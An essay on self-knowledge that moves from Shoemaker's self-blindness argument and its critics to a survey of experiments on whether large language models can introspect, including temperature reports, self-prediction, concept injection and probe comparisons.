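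Sydney Shoemaker argued that the link between having a belief and knowing that one has it is closer than either Carruthers or Nichols and Stich allow. He reasoned that if we detected our beliefs with an inner sense, someone could lose that sense and remain intelligent, as people who lose their sight do. She would still understand what beliefs are but could learn about her own only in the way other people learn about them. He called this condition self-blindness and argued that it is impossible.

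Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, set out his main argument, which concerns an imaginary man called George. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that George is self-blind but rational, and understands the word "believe".
2. He will see that there is something absurd about saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", and will avoid saying such things.
3. He will also see that he should give the same answer to "Is it raining?" and "Do you believe that it's raining?"
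4. If he goes on in this way, nothing he says or does will distinguish him from someone with ordinary self-knowledge.
5. If he could still be self-blind, we could not be sure that everyone else isn't self-blind too. It is better to conclude that he knows his own beliefs after all.

Shoemaker thought this was compatible with learning the concept of belief from a theory. His 1993 reply to the theory-theorists is titled "Special access lies down with theory-theory". As a functionalist, he defined mental states by their causes and effects, so he could say that one normal effect of a belief, in a rational person who has the concept of belief, is that she is aware of having it. A child could then need a theory to understand what a belief is, and have special access to her own beliefs once she understood. Her earlier mistakes would not make her self-blind, because a self-blind person already has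 the concept.

He later argued for a closer link. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes (2015) on his 2009 paper, he held that a belief, together with rationality and the necessary concepts, constitutes the belief that one has it. He concluded that nobody can falsely believe that she believes something, and that apparent mistakes of this kind are cases of contradictory beliefs. On this view, a student who opposes higher fees but sincerely says she believes in them must hold both beliefs. That redescribes the mistakes Carruthers relies on without showing that the student knows her own mind any better.

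Critics have questioned the argument about George at several points. Byrne and Paul imagine that George's cat has come in soaking wet and rain is forecast, yet he is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. His evidence suggests that it is raining, but his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it, so he should be puzzled in a way that reveals his self-blindness. Shoemaker answers that George must also consider that he has this evidence about the weather. But having the evidence involves believing that the cat is wet, and a self-blind man isn't supposed to know what he believes.

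The most damaging objection is that even if George comes to know his beliefs by working out how to answer questions about them, other people might not do it that way. Byrne and Paul compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green" so well that many don't find out about their condition until someone tests them. Their success doesn't show that nobody has normal colour vision. Similarly, a rational person might have George's reasoning as a backup and still rely on an inner sense. Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge, since George could have the knowledge without the awareness.

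This answer defends the inner sense but also makes it less necessary. If George can manage without one, our ability to say what we believe is no evidence that we have one. Shoemaker thought it absurd that everyone might be like George, but Carruthers believes something close to that. Fernández had objected that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, though he has done nothing that he could interpret. Carruthers agrees that Fernández can answer straight away, by checking his memory for whether there are any clowns there. On Carruthers's account, Fernández answers first, then learns what he believes by hearing his own answer.

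A further difficulty is that Shoemaker's argument concerns people who reason well. In the Brains Blog's *Book Symposium*, a critic of a similar argument by Declan Smithies doubts that we can learn from facts about ideally rational thinkers how ordinary people know what they believe. Ordinary people may have to rely on evidence, which can mislead them.

Shoemaker also argued that we can't rationally revise our beliefs unless we know that we have them, because otherwise we wouldn't see that they conflict. Fricke rejects this in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*. Byrne's example of a self-blind man who stops being a creationist (in Byrne and Boyle) supports Fricke. The man would lose his old belief about the age of life and gain a new one without noticing that he had changed his mind. His memory could still be working properly, since a memory that kept presenting the discarded belief as fact would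 be useless.

That is very like the three-year-old with the Smarties tube, who sensibly revises her belief after seeing what is inside, apparently without knowing that she ever believed anything else. If children keep a record of the facts but not of their own beliefs, that would explain the answers Wimmer and Hartl's children gave, though Saltmarsh's later results fit less easily.

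## Whether AI systems' self-reports draw on a self-model

Shoemaker's imaginary George works out the right answers to questions about his own beliefs without any inner sense. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem in practice. They readily generate reports of what they know, how sure they are and why they gave an answer. But they were trained to predict text, including many descriptions people have written of their own minds, so they can produce convincing self-descriptions whether or not they have any information about themselves.

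A language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens and calculates which token should come next. It does this in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the model's interpretation of the text so far. Activations change with every prompt. The model's weights, which are set during training and store what it has learned, stay the same during a conversation. Researchers can record and even change activations, so they can test a model's self-reports in ways that nobody could test a person's.

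### Four sources of a self-report

Suppose a user asks a model whether it is good at multiplying three-digit numbers, and it answers that it often makes mistakes. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that a true answer need not come from introspection. If the model was corrected many times in training, it could conclude from the corrections that it is bad at the task, and any other system that saw them could conclude the same about the model. The model could reach its answer in at least four ways.

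| Source | How it could lead to the answer |
|---|---|
| Current internal state | The model starts on a sum, and something in its activations marks the result as unreliable |
| Self-description learned in training | Its training taught it that it multiplies badly |
| Simulation of what it would do | It works out internally what it would say to such a sum and finds that the answer looks wrong |
| General knowledge of people and AI | It has read that language models are bad at arithmetic |

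Only the learned self-description is a self-model in the full sense, a stored representation of what the system is like. A model that simulates its own answer uses its own machinery instead of a description of it, just as you can find out whether you know the second verse of a song by starting to sing it.

General knowledge about language models helps a model describe itself only if it applies that knowledge to itself, so it needs at least the information that it is a language model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) found that a model can fail to make this connection. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. It usually denied having one, though one reply explained that traditional language models do.

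General knowledge of people can also produce self-reports that are plainly false. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its writing process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. Its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. A human poet might well have followed those steps, and the model had evidently learned how people describe writing a poem.

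### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require direct or private access. It fits the view that people understand themselves by applying their theory of mind to their own behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan trace this view to Gopnik and to Nisbett and Wilson, among others.

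The poem fails this test, but they argue that a different exchange passes it. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote a plain sentence about the size of elephants and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote a wild one about stampeding hordes and answered "high". The temperature affected the style, and the model inferred the temperature from the style.

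Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly report that you have a fever, and the fever helped to cause your report, but you learned of it by reading a thermometer. They propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

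| Source of the report | Introspection for Comșa and Shanahan? | Introspection for Song and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Current internal state | Yes, if it causes an accurate report | Yes, if no outsider could learn of it as reliably and cheaply |
| Learned self-description | No, because it doesn't depend on what is happening inside the model at the time | Possibly, if outsiders would need more computation to find out the same thing |
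| Simulation | Yes, if the simulated answer causes the report | No, if an outsider could simply run the model and look |
| General knowledge | Only if the model applies it to evidence that its own state produced, such as its sentence | No |

The thermometer example is convincing, but it is harder to accept that introspection must, by definition, be more reliable than any method an outsider could use as easily. If engineers built an easy-to-use scanner that read people's intentions more reliably than people report them, people would still be introspecting. The condition could also count consulting a stored self-description as introspection merely because it is easy to do. Song and colleagues defend the condition on practical grounds, since a model's self-reports are most useful when they reveal something that an outside evaluator could not find out as easily.

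They also tested the temperature reports on four newer models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

In a second experiment, each model also judged the temperature used to generate sentences from other models. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing. The reports therefore also fail the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that they only wanted to show what introspection might look like, and that they had said the model's judgments were not always right.

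### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people know more about the causes of their judgments than observers do. Binder and colleagues made a similar comparison between language models. They asked a model what it would do in a hypothetical situation, then put it in that situation and checked whether its prediction was correct.

In one task, the model had to suppose it was asked to complete a sentence that began "Near the summits of Mount", and name the second letter of the answer it would give. It wasn't asked for the answer itself, because it could have given that by ignoring the word "suppose" and completing the sentence. For other questions, it had to say whether its answer would be an odd or even number, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. It had to reply without first writing out any reasoning.

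Models were at first poor at answering questions about their own behaviour, scoring about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on 30,000 examples of such questions with the correct answers, and tested it on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in the examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

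To test whether the models had learned anything about themselves that another model could not, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the same number of facts about the first. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly predicted their own behavior and each other's.

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
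| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Out of a thousand questions about Llama, Llama would get about 485 right and GPT-4o about 318. Greater skill at this kind of task doesn't explain the gap, because Llama would then also have been better than GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o, and it was worse. The gap can't be due to one model being easier to predict either, since that would help both predictors equally. Self-predictions averaged 48.95% accuracy across the two models, and predictions of the other model averaged 34.2%. The difference of about 15 percentage points is the advantage of predicting oneself, after differences in skill and difficulty cancel out.

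GPT-4 showed a similar advantage, but GPT-3.5's was less than one percentage point. More training would probably not have let GPT-4o catch up with Llama, because its accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

A self-model learned from those 30,000 examples could explain how the models predicted themselves, but not easily why another model trained on the same kind of examples predicted them less well. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with the early layers working out that the sentence would continue with "Fuji" and the later layers picking out the "u". This would also explain why the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their answer, since a model may be unable to compose a long answer internally before producing its first token.

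Another experiment counts against a fixed self-description. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, so a stored description should have gone out of date. Instead, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

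If the models simulate themselves, they use something like Gordon's ascent routine for finding out what one believes. A model would only have to start answering the question and report one feature of the result, without inspecting its activations.

Whether this is introspection depends on the definition. Song and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access. But anyone with access to Llama could give it the prompt and look at the second letter of its answer, with about as much computation and fewer mistakes. So on a literal reading of Song and colleagues' definition, a model that predicts itself by simulation is not introspecting. Llama still has a way to predict its own answers that GPT-4o lacks, since GPT-4o cannot run Llama inside itself.

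The self-advantage also disappeared on a more practical task. Models sometimes change a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and Binder and colleagues trained models to predict when this kind of influence would change an answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Two models that are nearly the same

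Different companies trained Llama and GPT-4o on different text, so GPT-4o may be bad at predicting Llama for the same reason that a stranger is worse than an identical twin at guessing what you would order in a restaurant. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compares models with others that are nearly identical to them.

Researchers studied 21 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. Some of the OLMo models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model introspects, its self-reports should match its own internal knowledge better than they match that of a nearly identical model.

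The researchers could measure part of that knowledge directly, because a language model gives every sentence a probability. For two sentences that differ by one word, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", the model's internal preference is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of its possible answers. Then they compared how well a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences and those of another model. They used 294 sentence pairs, excluding pairs on which nearly all the models agreed.

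The models judged grammar well above chance by either measure. But a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities only weakly, with correlations that never exceeded 0.25, and they matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well. More similar models matched each other better, but a model matched itself no better than this similarity would predict. The result was the same when the researchers asked which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was nonsense and there was no right answer.

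This is a fair objection to reading too much into the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but it does not refute Binder and colleagues. They found an advantage only after training models to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues did not train theirs to do this. Song and colleagues also asked which sentence was better English, which is a question about English rather than about the model. A model that assigned a high probability to a common mistake would be right to call it a mistake, and its answer would then not match its own probabilities. The experiment shows that we can't infer a model's internal probabilities from its judgments about grammar, but a better test of introspection would ask which sentence the model was more likely to produce.

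### Reporting preferences that training put there

Morris and colleagues found that people can say how much each feature of a home mattered to their choices. Morris and Dillon Plunkett later tried a similar test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Common preferences, such as those for high ceilings and quiet streets, could be guessed, so *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gave the models preferences that could not.

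They invented 100 shoppers, including a Macbeth who was buying a flat and a Thor who was buying a refrigerator. Each shopper judged options by five attributes and had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings. The score of an option was the sum of its five attributes, each multiplied by its weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The shopper always took the option with the higher score. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing the models the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate what weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models could not infer the weights by rereading their choices.

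| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the shoppers' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The training also helped with 100 new shoppers whose preferences the models had to make up themselves, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

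An engineer could learn a good deal from these reports about what a model was weighing. But Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspected, because the training that instilled a preference might also have taught the models to describe it correctly. In that case, the reports would draw on a self-description that the models had learned without anyone stating it.

The description may also not be about the model at all. The prompts told the model to imagine being Macbeth. It may have learned from Macbeth's choices that he dislikes high ceilings, as it might have learned from the play that he is ambitious, and then used this knowledge of a character both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues built on an earlier experiment that avoids this problem. In that experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks, and the models then described themselves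 as risk-seeking. Those reports are about the models themselves, though they too could come from a learned self-description.

The second round of training resembles the way Jones trains Dick in Sellars's myth, and it leaves the same question open. The higher correlations don't show whether GPT-4o learned to detect the weights it was using or to infer them. Morris and colleagues had an outsider study the choices and estimate the weights, but these researchers did not, so they cannot say whether the models knew more about their own preferences than an observer would.

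### Noticing an altered state

A researcher can test whether a report depends on the model's current state by changing that state and seeing whether the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models, which are made by his employer, Anthropic. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about a certain word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave him a pattern of numbers that represented dust, which he added to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.

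The model had been told that a researcher might inject a thought in this way, and had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept or a close relative, and reported the injection before using the word for that concept. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injected thought from its own words, as any other reader could.

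Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and at the best strength. This is a best case, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have only about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably lower than 3%.

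He also tested seven older or smaller Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Sonnet 4, and they succeeded less often. Some experimental versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests gave many false alarms. Models that had only learned to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, reported injections no more often when there was one than when there was none.

Injecting a concept might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and found no increase in wrong answers at the strength he had used. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because that let it mention dust. But when he told it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of trials.

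In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean". The model denied detecting anything and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept affected what the model said but not what it said about itself, as the position of the stockings affected which pair Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers chose but not the reasons they gave.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but put a random word such as "bread" into its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called the word an accident. If he had added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word, or adding the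 right pattern only after the answer, did not have the same effect.

So the model's answer apparently depends on some record of what it was about to output, and not only on whether "bread" fits the sentence. This is better evidence of access to an earlier internal state than anything in the human studies of choice blindness, because the experimenter altered the state itself. It also shows how closely access and confabulation can go together, since the model's explanation for the word "bread" was invented.

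Lindsey accepts that his results don't establish everything he requires of introspection. A report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must not run through the model's own visible output, a condition that rules out the temperature reports. The model must also represent that it is in the state before saying so, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence that it does. He warns that the mechanism could be shallow and that the model's remarks about how a thought feels may be embellishment.

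### Strange prompts and strange states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that some apparent successes at introspection need no access to internal states. In a 2025 experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing examples from each group, the model could sort new sentences correctly, which seemed to require access to its own activations. But it could have relied on the content of the sentences, just as people could guess that a photograph of a spider had raised their pulse even if they couldn't feel it.

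Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the numbers representing the input words, before the model had processed them. It sorted the sentences at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B did. In a related version of the task, the labels had depended on whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers used arbitrary labels that could not be inferred from the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common label.

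They found the same problem in a test of whether Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B could report when a prompt contradicted what they had learned, for instance with the claim that Rome is the capital of France. The models chose the correct category out of three between 42% and 54% of the time. Classifiers given only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", scored between 48% and 57%.

Lindsey's method avoids this objection because the text is the same whether or not he injects a concept. But an injection was the only unusual event in his trials, so Singh and colleagues suspected that a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

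Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But they also often mistook the strange prompts for injections. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama scored near chance and Qwen 3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the original test and failed the new one. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever reported any intervention.

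This undermines the claim that these models recognise interference with their activations. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general, because knowing what is on your mind is different from knowing how it got there. Someone with a tune in her head can report the tune correctly without knowing whether she heard it on the radio or remembered it. Singh and colleagues accept this distinction. They could not repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot alter those models' activations.

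They also want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's other representations, a condition nobody has yet met. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would be accurate and would respond to the internal state, but they doubt that it would monitor that state in any interesting sense. Nichols and Stich ask less of people, since the monitoring mechanism they propose only copies a belief and labels it.

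Such a copying mechanism would at least deliver the content of a thought. But Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald conclude in a 2026 paper, *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*, that models can detect that something has disturbed them without reliably identifying what. Singh and colleagues regard this as the criticism closest to their own. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the signal would resemble Gopnik's vague "Cartesian buzz". Lindsey's successes needed more than a buzz, because he required models to name the right concept. However, his models failed in most trials, and they sometimes named a concept when he injected random patterns with no known meaning.

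Uzay Macar and colleagues studied how detection works inside a model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They told models that half the trials would contain no injection, and scored detecting a thought separately from naming it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Macar's group traced yes-or-no detection to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. That fits Lindsey's failure to find detection in models trained only to predict text. Singh and colleagues describe the work as a first step towards showing that a separate monitoring process exists.

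### Information that a model has but does not report

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that an injection can itself bias a model towards answering yes, as Ely Hahami and colleagues found in 2025. Lindsey saw no such bias in Claude Opus 4.1, but other models may differ. Hahami's group therefore used a question that a general tendency to say yes would not help a model answer. They showed the model several numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which one.

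Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B, a model whose makers have published versions from every stage of its training, using nine sentences. They compared the model's answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier they had trained to find the disturbed sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Guessing would identify the right sentence 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
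|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, then, the model contained almost all the information it needed but could not report any of it. The widening pupils in the choice blindness study suggested that something similar may happen in people.

By the end of its basic training, the model was correct about nine times in ten, far more often than Claude in Lindsey's test. But a probe could find the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained version of the network with random weights, so the disturbance leaves a trace that almost any reader of the activations could pick up. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task doesn't imply any wider access to the model's own computation. They also chose the conditions in the table after seeing which worked best. When they disturbed a later layer with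 the same relative strength, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control states that only they have access to. In neurofeedback, a person watches a display of some aspect of her brain activity and learns by trial and error to change that activity. The researchers told a model to repeat the same sentence 50 times and maximise a score, without saying what the score was based on. The score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive the model's activations were. Since the words never changed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations in some other way.

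The test covered Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the model's activations or its later description of the sentence showed a statistically significant shift in the rewarded direction. All the effects were small, and 19 of the 45 came from Qwen3 8B.

Lindsey had found that Claude models could do something that looks similar. The models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while copying out an unrelated sentence than when told not to. But Lindsey's instruction named the target, whereas Aoki's models had to discover it. The weak performance of Aoki's models is also poor evidence against introspection, because a person can know that her heart is racing and be unable to slow it down.

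Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested, although results among the others did not improve steadily with capability. GPT-3.5 showed almost none of the self-advantage that GPT-4o did. These models' failures therefore do not establish limits on what language models can do.

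### What carries over from the debate about people

Researchers who ask whether an AI system introspects often do so because they want to know whether to trust what it says about itself. The debate about human self-knowledge suggests that these are separate questions. A woman who learns from her diary that she is always miserable in February has learned something true and useful about herself without introspecting. Similarly, GPT-4o's reports about its weights could help an engineer even if they come from a stored self-description. The engineer would then need to know how that description gets updated, since a change to the model might make it false.

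A system and an outsider may predict the system's behavior equally well but in different ways. Llama and GPT-4o, for example, were about equally good at predicting when Llama would give way to a user's influence. Those results could come from Llama simulating its own reaction while GPT-4o relied on patterns in the examples it had seen, or from both relying on patterns.

Some arguments about human self-knowledge apply poorly to language models. People trust each other's fluent, confident self-reports partly because they assume the speaker has something to report. A model that has read millions of such reports can imitate them, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that it has anything to report. In Carruthers's ISA theory, people use one faculty to interpret themselves and others, but they have private evidence about themselves, such as inner speech. When a model writes out its reasoning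 before it answers, that text plays a role something like inner speech, but a developer can read it too. If a model learned about itself only by interpreting this text, it would have no privileged access, because an outsider could learn just as much from the same transcript.

These experiments test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, or whether its reports respond to its internal states. None of them tests whether one mechanism attributes mental states both to oneself and to others, which psychologists dispute for children and adults. A model could pass all of them using the same mechanism it uses to predict what characters in a story will think, or using an entirely separate one.
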